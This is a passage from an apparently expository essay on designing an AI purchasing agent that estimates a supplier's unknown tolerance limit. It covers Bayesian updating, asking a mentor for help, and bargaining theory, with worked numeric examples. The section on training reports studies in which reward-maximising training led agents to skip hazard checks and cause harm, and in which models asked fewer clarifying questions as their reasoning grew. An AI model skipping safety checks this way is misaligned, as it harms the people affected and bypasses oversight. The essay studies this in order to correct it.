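If the limit is at zero, the probability that an episode is unsafe is σ(Ĉ). The model learns the order of episodes well, but not how bad the worst ones are. Suppose the costs of four years are 1, 2, 3 and 60, and the average must not exceed 5. A model that estimates them as 1, 2, 3 and 6 has the right order and labels the same year as unsafe. But its estimates average 3, so it accepts a policy whose true average is 16.5. Real costs are often skewed like this because one violation leads to others, and a single crossing might set off a dispute that lasts all year.

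Li and colleagues correct for this by changing the probability for unsafe episodes to σ(Ĉ − δ), where δ is positive. When Ĉ = 1, the ordinary model gives a 73% probability that the episode is unsafe. Setting δ = 1 lowers this to 50%, so training pushes the estimated cost higher. Agents trained with this correction kept their average true cost below the limit in all six simulated robot tasks, while agents trained with the ordinary model exceeded it in five. On a navigation task with a limit of 20, the average true cost was 18.5 with the correction and 27.0 without.

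These results relied on people labelling new episodes while the agent trained. A version that used only old data exceeded the limit on both tasks where Li and colleagues tried it, averaging 22.7 on the navigation task. A manufacturer with one supplier also has only old data, because it can't create new crossings of the supplier's limit for its staff to label. The method also assumes that people's judgements contain no errors. Both problems are reasons to keep a margin below a limit learned this way.

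### Learning from who gets punished

Records of punishment are more direct evidence of a counterparty's limit than records of restraint. If a customer asks for 40% off and the supplier withdraws its credit terms in response, we learn that the request exceeded the supplier's tolerance, which we could not learn from twenty cautious customers.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, trained agents in two simulated games where they could punish each other with a beam that froze the target for 25 steps. Every agent received a report of each opportunity to punish, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Each agent used these reports to train a classifier to predict which behaviour the group would punish. It then received a bonus for punishing behaviour that the classifier predicted the group would punish,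 and a penalty for punishing anything else.

In one game, berries grew faster when more of them were the same colour. Groups with the classifier were better at settling on one colour and earned more overall. Some groups settled on blue, although every agent preferred red or green. An agent therefore can't infer a norm just from what would be best for everybody.

In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did better than agents with no classifier but worse than agents with access to all the reports. A buyer can likewise gain by pooling records with other customers. The researchers also had to stop training the classifier partway through, because the groups' earnings otherwise fell. One of their explanations is that once agents stopped committing an offence, the classifier received no more examples of it and stopped recognising it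 as an offence. An agent that respects a limit faces the same risk, so it should keep its old records of punishments after the punishments stop.

The classifier's labels can be wrong because it counts every unused opportunity to punish as approval and every use of the beam as disapproval, although agents also fired at rivals to get their berries. If the supplier punished three out of ten requests for 40% off, a classifier of this kind would put the chance of punishment at about 30%. But the supplier might object to all ten requests and act on only three, or it might object to none and have punished three times for other reasons. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs to know how reliably the supplier punishes things it definitely objects to.

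### What pointless rules reveal

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) suggest that silly rules can provide evidence about a counterparty's limit. They define a silly rule as one whose observance gives nobody else a direct material benefit. Their example is the Awá of Brazil, whose men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others, who use only dark feathers, mock him. An AI system that copied only the useful parts of arrow-making would break the group's rules.

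Silly rules can help members of a group judge whether other people will enforce the important ones. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, a bystander either always punishes violations or never does, and agents estimate the share of punishers by counting. With a starting count of α punishers and β non-punishers, the estimated chance that the next bystander will punish is

α / (α + β),

and each observation adds 1 to one of the counts. Breaches of silly rules cost the victim nothing, so a group with many such rules gives its members many cheap observations. In simulated groups of 100 agents, those with many cheap silly rules kept more members after a false scare that few people were punishing. When there really were too few punishers for the group to be worth joining, they broke up sooner. If silly rules were too expensive to enforce, however, groups with many of them collapsed. *Silly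 rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by reinforcement.

Suppose the supplier insists on a reference number on every order, even though its software can match orders without one. Customers have left the number out ten times, and the supplier has sent back eight of those orders. If α and β both start at 1, the estimated enforcement rate is 9/12, or 75%.

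This estimate applies to discounts only if the supplier is about as strict about them as it is about reference numbers. This is always true in the model, because the same bystanders punish both kinds of violation. In a real company, a clerk might check reference numbers while a sales director handles discounts. The director may be more lenient with a big customer, or may notice a price demand more reliably than the clerk notices a missing number. The best evidence would come from an important rule that the director also enforces, such as a payment deadline.

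### Language models copy too much

A buyer's agent might be a language model, which could work out the supplier's rules by reading its correspondence, without a separate algorithm. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn a hidden rule from how a group treats them. A small model, Gemma-3 4B, joined two other models to answer difficult exam questions. They shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a secret rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", and otherwise answered "No response." Wynn and colleagues used 48 such rules, chosen so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

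Newcomers that only remembered the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rules, even when a frontier model, Claude Sonnet, wrote their messages. Adding a component designed to infer the rule and edit the newcomer's messages helped considerably, though results varied by type of rule.

The researchers then gave the two established members personal habits that the group didn't enforce. The newcomers copied these too, and the better they followed the rule, the more habits they copied. One component compared accepted messages with rejected ones, which should have separated the rule from the habits. It copied fewer habits but still copied some. In one case, the rule was to include a particular symbol, but the model's written description of the rule also required a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

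Models kept copying even when it left fewer words for the answer. Replies were limited to 200 words, and some established members began theirs with long extras such as a sonnet. Accuracy and success at following the rule both fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model for the component. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

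If the buyer's agent copied every habit of successful customers, it would waste money but rarely offend the supplier. The more serious problem is that the agent doesn't know which habits matter. If a customer on good terms pays early, orders in bulk and asks for 20% off, the agent can't tell which of these it could safely change. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should check whether the group would still have punished a message without a given feature. A designer can apply the same test to the records by comparing customers that differ in only one respect. A language model is still useful for finding relevant cases in the correspondence, but a separate calculation should turn those cases into probabilities.

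### Turning the evidence into F

The following procedure combines the evidence into F(x), the agent's probability that θ lies below x. It uses ordinary Bayesian updating, with a correction for violations that the counterparty didn't punish.

1. List past demands on the counterparty, including those by other customers, with their size and what followed. Count a repeated demand by one customer only once, because a supplier that missed it in March will probably miss it in April.
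2. Choose a starting distribution for θ. Give extra weight to precedents and to levels where other customers seem to stop. Restraint should affect only this starting point, because it may reflect caution.
3. Estimate the enforcement rate e, which is the chance that the counterparty punishes a demand above θ. Also estimate the false-alarm rate f, which is the chance that it punishes a customer whose demand was below θ.
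4. For each possible θ, work out how probable the recorded responses are. A demand above θ draws punishment with probability e and escapes it with probability 1 − e. For a demand below θ, the probabilities are f and 1 − f.
5. Multiply these results by the starting distribution and rescale them to add up to 1. F(x) is the total for all values of θ below x.

Suppose the consortium obtains fuller records covering nine customers. Four asked for 30% off and two asked for 40%, and the supplier punished none of them. Three asked for 50%, and the supplier punished two of them. Let e be 0.75 and f be 0.05, and let every θ between 0 and 1 be equally likely at the start.

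| Where θ lies | Starting probability | Probability of these records | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 30% | 0.00003 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10% | 0.0072 | 6.0% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 10% | 0.1034 | 86.6% |
| Above 0.5 | 50% | 0.0017 | 7.3% |

For example, if θ is between 0.4 and 0.5, the six smaller demands were acceptable, and the probability that all six escaped punishment is 0.95⁶. The three larger demands crossed the threshold, and the probability of their pattern of responses is 0.75² × 0.25. The product of the two probabilities is 0.1034.

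F(0.4) is therefore about 6% and F(0.5) about 93%. A designer who treated every unpunished demand as proof of tolerance would have set F(0.5) to zero, because one customer asked for 50% off and wasn't punished.

The result is sensitive to the inputs, so the designer should vary them:

| Change to the example | F(0.3) | F(0.4) | F(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 6% | 93% |
| The supplier punishes only 30% of crossings | 22% | 46% | 91% |
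| A precedent gives a 40% starting chance that θ is exactly 0.3 | 0.1% | 33% | 95% |
| The two punished customers are missing from the records | Below 0.1% | 0.4% | 5% |

The second row shows the effect of the correction. If the supplier rarely punishes anything, six unpunished demands are weak evidence that it tolerated them. The last row shows why the designer should look for former customers. If the supplier dropped the two customers it punished, a list of current customers would omit them, and a demand of 50% would look almost safe.

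The designer also has to allow for differences between the buyer and the customers in the records. One way is to estimate the chance that the supplier would treat the buyer like those customers, then weight F by that chance and the starting distribution by the remainder. If the chance is 80%, F(0.4) rises from 6% to 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 40%, or about 13%.

An agent that repeats a demand every month should base its decision on F(x), without multiplying it by the enforcement rate e. When e is low, any one crossing will probably go unpunished, which can lead the agent to demand more, but repeated crossings will probably be punished sooner or later.

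## Asking instead of testing

Records can't settle every case. If no customer has ever asked the supplier for free storage, the agent's estimate of how the supplier would react is mostly the designer's starting guess. The agent could test this by making the request, but with only one supplier, exceeding its tolerance would do too much damage. The agent can instead ask how the supplier would react, if somebody knows the answer and has a reason to give it honestly, and if asking does no harm in itself. It could ask a supervisor who knows the supplier, a third party, or the supplier itself.

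### Asking a supervisor

Plaut and colleagues modelled an agent that can cause irreversible harm but can also ask a mentor for help. At each step t, the agent faces a situation xₜ and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. Let μₜ(x, a) be the probability that action a in situation x avoids irreversible harm at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding irreversible harm for all T steps is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes them and learns only from the mentor's answers.

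To decide when an old answer still applies, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′,

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Advice given for a similar situation is almost as safe as advice for the present one, and the constant L limits how fast its safety falls as the two situations become less similar.

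Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, turn this into a rule:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor recommended that same action.
3. If the distance is at most ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor would do, and stores the answer.

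The agent also asks at random now and then, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

Suppose the buyer's agent describes each request by the discount in percentage points and the payment time in weeks, and that ε = 2. The purchasing manager has approved 20% off with payment in 4 weeks and rejected 35% off with the same payment time.

| Request | Proposed action | Distance to nearest matching answer | What the agent does |
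|---|---|---|---|
| 21% off, 4 weeks | Send | 1 | Sends it |
| 34% off, 4 weeks | Drop | 1 | Drops it |
| 33% off, 4 weeks | Send | 13 | Asks |
| 20% off, 10 weeks | Send | 6 | Asks |
| 20% off, 4 weeks, supplier's main rival copied in | Send | 0 | Sends it |

In the third row, the manager's closest answer was a rejection, so it doesn't support sending the request. The last row is a mistake because the agent's description of a request omits the recipient, which makes an insulting message look identical to one the manager approved.

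If the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, Plaut and colleagues prove two guarantees. With n features describing each situation, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

- extra risk of harm compared with the mentor ≲ T^(−1/(2n+2))
- share of steps that need a question ≲ T^(−1/(2n+2))

Both shrink towards zero as the number of steps T grows. The agent's average reward also provably approaches the mentor's, even though the agent can't undo its mistakes. But progress is slow when situations are complicated. Halving the bound on the share of questions takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and 4,096 times as many with five.

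The 2024 paper proves that, without the restriction to simple policies, an agent whose rate of asking questions falls to zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause harm the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another.

Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm that covers the simple case of a manager who approves every discount up to some level and rejects the rest. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into g intervals and asks once in each. When the agent has used an interval often enough, the algorithm splits it in half and asks again in any half where it has no answer yet. The agent asks at most 5g questions, and its extra risk over the whole period is at most 4LT/g².

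Let L = 1, so that each percentage point above the manager's level adds at most one percentage point of risk. With 10,000 requests and g = 1,000, the agent asks at most 5,000 questions and adds at most 4% to the risk. With only 120 requests, one a month, keeping the bound below 10% requires g = 70, which allows up to 350 questions, more than the number of requests. The agent might as well ask every time, since a purchasing manager can easily answer one question a month. The guarantee is more useful for an agent that handles thousands of requests.

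### When the supervisor's answer isn't enough

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. If the manager's judgement carries a 10% risk of losing the supplier, an agent that learns perfectly will carry the same risk. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to abandon the application.

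*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a different agent that hands control to a mentor, and its safety guarantee likewise depends on mentors never causing the bad event. A mentor has to start from the situation the agent has created, so a manager who takes over after the agent has offended the supplier may have no safe reply left. The designer can test a supervisor before relying on them by describing old requests from the records and asking them to predict the supplier's response.

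Local generalization can also fail. Suppose that, because of a precedent, the supplier tolerates 30% off but leaves at anything more, and the manager approves requests up to 30%. If the agent applies that approval to a request for 30.1%, the supplier will leave. L would have to be at least 1,000, which makes the bound on harm useless. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, avoiding harm can be impossible even when the mentor's policy is simple.

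Their later paper discusses a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 mm. They reply that a good description would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as dissimilar. In the supplier case, the designer could add a feature for whether a request exceeds the precedent, but would have to know about the precedent first. A cautious manager also helps. If the manager stops at 25%, a request for 25.1% that the agent wrongly sends is still below the supplier's limit.

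Finally, the agent has to recognise unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume the agent can measure similarity perfectly, but acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem.

### Training can discourage questions

An agent that can ask may learn not to. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that looked harmless but had a hidden hazard in about 10% of cases. Checking first slightly reduced the reward every time and helped only when the hazard was present. Acting directly earned more on average, so training that maximised average reward made agents check less.

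A larger penalty for harm did not restore the checks. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and rescales their scores within the group. If 15 of 16 attempts do equally well and one ends in disaster, that attempt scores −3.87 after rescaling, whether the original loss was 10 or 1,000.

Dong and colleagues instead gave the worst attempts in each group exponentially more weight. The table shows how often agents caused harm when the hazard was present, for two open language models on two benchmarks.

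| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4% | 86.1% | 27.9% |

The new method beat GRPO every time, but three of the four agents still often caused harm. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that language models generally asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. A designer who wants the buyer's agent to consult the manager should therefore enforce this outside the model, for example by blocking unfamiliar requests until the manager answers.

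### Why the counterparty's answer is unreliable

The supplier knows its own limit better than any purchasing manager does, but like the states in Fearon's model, it has an incentive to understate its tolerance. In that model, announcements that carry no penalty do not change the risk of war unless the other side picks its demands at random.

Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, studies a state that doesn't know whether its target is tough or weak. Suppose the state would win a war with probability 0.5, at a cost to itself of 0.2, while a war would cost a tough target 0.1 and a weak one 0.3. A tough target will then accept a demand of up to 0.6 and a weak one up to 0.8. The state does best to demand 0.8 if it thinks the chance of a tough target is below

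(0.3 − 0.1) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%,

and 0.6 otherwise. A weak target that can push this estimate above 40% saves itself 0.2, so it has every reason to sound tough.

A counterparty may even refuse a demand it could tolerate, to discourage later ones. If a second dispute could follow, and both sides value it half as much as the first, a weak target in Sechser's model will refuse any first demand above 0.7. It would rather fight a war now than reveal that it would accept a demand of 0.8 next time. A supplier might similarly turn down a discount it could afford, so a refusal doesn't prove that the request was above θ.

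Asking can also reveal the asker's plans. In 1939 Soviet negotiators pointed to a map and repeatedly asked the Finns, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns recognized the tactic at once and refused to go along with it. Fearon recounts that in July 1914 the German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war, because asking would have revealed Germany's support for Austria's plans and made Germany look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. Russia did warn Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders had expected "some blustering" and took little notice.

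Silence is no more reliable. Reich (2025) argues in *Dynamic Screening* that highly resolved states don't bother to convince their rivals, because they have the least to lose from fighting. In Reich's model, two states can fight, concede or wait, and each loses something by waiting. The most resolved states fight early and the least resolved concede early, so those still negotiating much later are probably moderately resolved. A supplier with a full order book may likewise leave without warning. An opponent can also refuse to answer because it benefits from keeping its limits vague.

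### Answers worth believing

One reason to believe an answer is that the counterparty gave something up to back it. Fearon points out that a signal, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance, is informative if a less resolved state would not want to send it. Suppose a believed warning would save the supplier 0.2 a month for a year, or 2.4 in total, and the supplier backs up its warning by turning away the buyer's next large order. A supplier that badly needs the order would lose 3 by turning it away, while one with plenty of other customers would lose 1. Only the second gains from the signal, so the buyer should believe the warning.

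But costly signals are dangerous between states, because the steps that make a threat believable can also raise the risk of war. Reich would read them as a sign that the state is eager to avoid a fight. The two theories differ on what these signals mean, but neither supports treating their absence as permission.

A record of honesty can make a statement credible even when making it requires no sacrifice. Sartori (2002) argues in *The Might of the Pen* that states value such a record because a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate afterwards. The agent can check what happened when other customers ignored the supplier's warnings. If the supplier followed through on most of those warnings, the next one is probably genuine.

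Some questions also give the counterparty less reason to lie. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, observes that states often admit to caring less about one issue than another. In 1961 President Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, "We are not now talking about Laos", while insisting that the United States would make no concessions over Berlin. The buyer's agent could ask the supplier whether it would rather give a larger discount or wait longer for payment. A supplier that lies invites pressure for the concession it minds more. However, the answer only ranks the two concessions and doesn't reveal the level of θ.

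Asking also works better when both sides want to avoid crossing the threshold. A supplier that would lose heavily if the relationship ended has a reason to warn a buyer that is about to demand too much. It still has a reason to understate its tolerance, so its refusal is weaker evidence than its acceptance. If it says it can live with 40% off, the buyer can usually believe it, because the answer costs the supplier money. The exception is a counterparty that wants an excuse for a conflict.

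A third party's motives affect its credibility. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a mediator who only wants peace will say the other side is ready to fight whether or not that is true, so nobody has reason to believe the claim. A mediator who shares the listener's interests is more credible when advising restraint. The buyer would therefore find such advice more convincing from a consultant who earns a share of the savings than from a trade association that wants everyone to get along.

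### Ask, infer or hold back

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that asks a question only if the expected value of asking, minus a penalty for the question, is higher than the value of acting at once. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It often acted without asking when users could easily correct a mistake afterwards. Acting without asking also makes sense for a buyer whose supplier would respond to a crossed threshold with at most a mild complaint.

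The same comparison works for a tolerance threshold if the agent can also stay at a demand that it knows to be safe. Let

- q be the chance, from the records, that the new demand crosses θ;
- G be the gain if the supplier tolerates it;
- ℓ be the loss if it doesn't;
- k be the cost of asking, including any offence or information the question gives away;
- a be the chance that the answer is "go ahead" when the demand is tolerable;
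- b be the chance that the answer is "go ahead" when it isn't.

Compared with holding back, which is worth 0, the other two options are worth

infer from the records and act: (1 − q)G − qℓ

ask, and act only on "go ahead": (1 − q)aG − qbℓ − k.

The agent chooses the option with the highest value. Suppose G = 1 and k = 0.05, and the purchasing manager is right nine times out of ten, so a = 0.9 and b = 0.1.

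| Chance of crossing, q | Loss, ℓ | Infer and act | Ask the manager | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 0.92 | 0.83 | Infer and act |
| 30% | 3 | −0.20 | 0.49 | Ask |
| 2% | 50 | −0.02 | 0.73 | Ask |
| 30% | 50 | −14.30 | −0.92 | Hold back |

In the last row, even the manager's approval isn't enough, because a wrong answer would do too much damage. The agent would need to consult a more reliable adviser or make a smaller demand.

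Asking the supplier is worth less. If it says "too much" nine times out of ten whatever its limit is, a = b = 0.1, and the question is worth 0.1 × (−0.20) − 0.05 = −0.07 in the second row. If it instead approves a fifth of tolerable demands and only 1% of intolerable ones, asking is worth about 0.08, because its approvals, though rare, are reliable evidence that a demand is tolerable.

These values are averages, so a designer with a single supplier should also cap the risk. In the second row, a demand the manager has approved still has a 4.5% chance of crossing θ. If the designer accepts at most a 3% chance, the agent should hold back despite the approval.

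## Choosing how far to go when one crossing ends the relationship

Once the agent has an estimate of F, it still has to choose a demand. Suppose θ is fixed and the supplier leaves for good the first time a demand exceeds it. It may seem sensible to start low and ask for a little more each month, learning about θ along the way. Johari and Schmit proved that this never beats choosing the right demand at the start and repeating it. The right demand is the x that maximises

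r(x) × (1 − F(x)),

where r(x) is the monthly reward from a tolerated demand of x, and 1 − F(x) is the chance that the supplier tolerates it. The agent would choose the same demand if it expected to deal with the supplier only once. The proof assumes that the agent knows r and F, and that only one x achieves the maximum.

### Why gradual probing doesn't pay

Johari and Schmit compare two policies. Under the first, the agent asks for y this month and a larger amount, z, next month. Under the second, it asks for z in both months. If θ is below y, the supplier leaves this month under either policy. The choice therefore matters only if θ is at least y, so the agent can choose as if it already knew this. If z is the best demand next month, when the agent does know that θ is at least y, then z is also the best demand now.

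Adding up the rewards leads to the same result. In month t, the agent collects r(xₜ) only if the supplier has tolerated every demand so far, and the chance of that is at most 1 − F(xₜ). The total expected reward is therefore at most

r(x₀)(1 − F(x₀)) + γ r(x₁)(1 − F(x₁)) + γ² r(x₂)(1 − F(x₂)) + ….

Apart from the discounting, every term has the same form, so the same x makes each of them as large as possible.

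In the supplier example, the reward is the discount itself and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The agent therefore maximises x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 0.5. The table compares a constant demand of 0.5 with a gradual approach to it.

| Month | Gradual demand | Chance the supplier is still there | Expected reward, gradual | Expected reward, constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
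| 2 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 5 onwards | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With γ = 0.9, the gradual policy earns 2.22 in total and the constant one earns 2.5. Both end up losing the supplier half the time. The agent learns more about θ by going slowly, but it has no use for the information, because it can find out that a supplier's limit is 0.35 only by losing that supplier.

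Once the counterparty has accepted a demand of 0.5, the agent's average estimate of θ is 0.75, but raising the demand to 0.6 would still lower the expected monthly reward from 0.5 to 0.48, because the rise has a 20% chance of ending the relationship. Gieczewski (2023), in *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, explains why an accepted demand is no reason to ask for more. A slightly larger demand earns a little more from most counterparties and loses a few that were close to their limit. This trade-off is the same whether or not the less tolerant ones have already left. In the supplier example, acceptance of 0.5 doubles the probability of every remaining value of θ, including the values at which a rise would end the relationship. If the threshold is fixed, it is therefore a mistake for an agent to keep asking for more because earlier demands were accepted.

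The best demand doesn't depend on the discount factor, which Johari and Schmit find remarkable. A patient buyer has more to lose if the supplier leaves, but it also has more to gain from a large price discount that lasts for years, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Most buyers start with some demand the supplier has already accepted. If that demand is 0.3, the agent does best to move to 0.5 in one step, with a 29% chance of crossing the threshold. If it is 0.6, the agent should stay there. *Threatening Thresholds* (Diekert, 2015) found a similar pattern for a natural resource that collapses if its users take more than an unknown amount. If it is worth taking more at all, users push beyond the known safe level once, and they push less far when that level is more valuable. The published version adds that gradual testing can be worthwhile instead if the damage depends on how far users exceed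 the threshold. Similarly, the agent has a reason to take small steps if the supplier charges a small fee for slightly excessive demands, but not if the supplier leaves after any excess.

The agent doesn't always fully control how hard it presses. For example, the same discount may hurt the supplier more when exchange rates move against the supplier. In *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2026) studied a reserve that fluctuates at random and changes irreversibly if it falls to an unknown level. The decision maker needs to track only the current reserve and the lowest level it has reached. While the reserve stays above that low, it can't tip, and the decision maker learns nothing new about where the tipping point is. A buyer's agent could similarly record the heaviest burden the supplier has tolerated. If θ is fixed, only a heavier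 burden is risky.

### Counterparties that look ahead

In Johari and Schmit's model, a user leaves when a demand exceeds θ, without considering later demands. A real supplier might leave early because it expects worse terms, or stay because it hopes for better ones. Tirole (2016), in *From Bottom of the Barrel to Cream of the Crop*, studied relationships in which only the most motivated counterparties remain over time. By contrast, a shop that sells a durable product sells to its keenest customers first, so it is tempted to cut the price for the reluctant ones who remain. A buyer whose remaining suppliers are the most tolerant would seem to have good reason to demand more.

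Tirole found conditions under which the buyer doesn't raise its demand over time. As Gieczewski restates the result, the buyer makes the demand that would be best in a single dealing and repeats it every month. Because the demand never changes, suppliers gain nothing by leaving early to avoid a higher one or by waiting for a lower one. Those that find the terms unbearable therefore quit in the first month, and the rest stay.

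The buyer does not need a binding promise to keep its demand constant. If it could commit to a schedule of demands at the start, it would choose a constant one and would not want to change it later. The exception is when the supplier is more patient than the buyer. The buyer could then do better by promising very small demands in later years, which would persuade the supplier to accept large ones now. But the buyer would want to break that promise once those years arrived, so without an enforceable long-term contract, its best option is still a constant demand.

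Gieczewski notes that the same model describes repeated crises between states. The demand x is the share of a disputed resource that one state claims, and θ is how much its rival would lose from a war. The model extends Fearon's model of a single crisis to a long series of crises, in which the rival's acceptance of one claim gives the first state no reason to make a larger one later.

Saleh and Tirole (2021), in *Taxing Identity*, compared this kind of theory with evidence from Egypt after the Arab conquest of 641. Non-Muslims paid a poll tax that they could escape by converting to Islam. Conversion was final because the penalty for leaving Islam was death. The theory predicts that if rulers care only about revenue and conditions stay the same, the tax will remain constant and nobody will convert after the first period. Coptic chronicles, however, record further tax rises and waves of conversion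 over the following centuries, although they became less frequent.

Saleh and Tirole conclude that some rulers wanted converts as well as money. They counted a caliph as pious if Muslim histories did not describe him as a drinker, and found that pious caliphs were 29% more likely to raise the poll tax. For these rulers, losing taxpayers to conversion was partly a success. The designer of a buyer's agent should check its reward for similar incentives. For example, a bonus for reducing the number of suppliers gives the agent a reason to demand more than 0.5.

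### Putting a price on the loss of the supplier

A demand of 0.5 is a poor result for a manufacturer, because an agent that purely maximises reward loses half its suppliers, all in the first month. The calculation counts the discounts the buyer misses after a supplier leaves, but not other damage, such as a halted production line.

Let C be this one-off loss. Losing C once is equivalent to losing

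k = (1 − γ)C

every month from then on, because k + γk + γ²k + … = k / (1 − γ) = C. The agent can therefore treat each month without the supplier as a month with a reward of −k. Every month still has the same formula, so a constant demand is still best. In the supplier example, the agent now maximises

x(1 − x) − kx.

The slope of this expression is 1 − 2x − k, which is zero at

x* = (1 − k) / 2.

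The next table applies this formula with γ = 0.9. Because every θ is equally likely, the best demand equals the chance of crossing.

| Loss from a crossing, C | Monthly equivalent, k | Best demand | Chance of losing the supplier | Average monthly discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.188 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.048 |
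| 9.8 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.010 |
| 10 or more | 1 or more | 0 | 0% | 0 |

With a penalty of C = 2, the agent loses ten fewer suppliers in every hundred and gives up only 4% of its average discount. But bringing the risk of losing a supplier down to 1% requires C = 9.8, which is nearly ten times the largest possible monthly reward (1, for free parts) and almost as much as the best conceivable supplier could ever be worth to the buyer. If a designer sets the penalty at two or three months' savings because that sounds severe, the agent will still lose more than a third of new suppliers.

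The formula is the same for a supplier that has already accepted 0.3, except that the agent never needs to go below 0.3. It should ask for more only if x* is above 0.3, which requires C to be below 4. If a halted production line would cost the manufacturer 50, the agent should keep the discount at 0.3.

### Capping the chance of crossing instead

The alternative to a penalty is a direct cap on the chance of crossing. The agent then chooses the best demand x for which F(x) is at most, say, 0.01. If every θ is equally likely, that demand is x = 0.01, the same as with C = 9.8. Because the demand never changes, the agent can cross only in the first month, so 1% is the chance of crossing over the whole relationship.

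The two methods respond differently to changes in γ or order size. Suppose the designer keeps C at 9.8 but raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 so that the agent will plan further ahead. Then k falls to 0.098 and the best demand rises from 0.01 to 0.45, which raises the chance of losing the supplier from 1% to 45%. The same thing happens if the buyer's orders grow tenfold while C stays the same, because each percentage point of discount is then worth ten times as much. Neither change affects a cap. I think the cap is therefore the better choice for a manufacturer with one supplier, unless the manufacturer can estimate C reliably and will update it whenever the reward changes.

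Both methods depend heavily on F. The table shows what happens if the agent has better evidence about the supplier, using two earlier examples: the precedent that makes a limit of exactly 0.3 likely, and the records of nine other customers.

| The agent's beliefs about θ | Best demand if only reward counts | Chance of crossing | Demand under a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value equally likely | 0.50 | 50% | 0.01 |
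| 40% chance of exactly 0.3, the rest spread evenly | 0.30 | 18% | 0.017 |
| Records of nine customers | 0.40 | 6% | 0.315 |
| The same records, with a 20% chance that they don't apply | 0.40 | 13% | 0.05 |

With the records, even an agent that cares only about reward takes a much smaller risk. It stops at 0.40 because most of the possible limits lie just above that. A precedent can have a similar effect even when it is unlikely to set the limit. In the second row, the agent would still stop at 0.30 if it gave the precedent only a 12% chance of setting the limit.

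The last two rows show that doubt about whether the records apply to this buyer sharply lowers the demand a strict cap permits. Under a 1% cap, the records raise the permitted demand from 0.01 to 0.315, but a 20% chance that the supplier would treat this buyer differently from the nine customers lowers it to 0.05. At that level, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from that 20% chance, so more records of the same nine customers would hardly help. The designer would do better to find out whether the supplier sees the buyer as similar to them.

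### When tolerance varies from month to month

If θ instead takes a new random value each month, a constant demand is still best, because a supplier that stays presents the agent with exactly the same problem the next month. But the agent now risks a crossing every month, and its total expected reward is

r(x)(1 − F(x)) / (1 − γ(1 − F(x))).

In the supplier example with γ = 0.9, this is highest at a demand of about 0.24. That demand is less than half the one for a fixed threshold, but the relationship is much less secure. The supplier has a 76% chance of staying each month and less than a 4% chance of staying for a whole year. Any demand above zero will eventually end the relationship.

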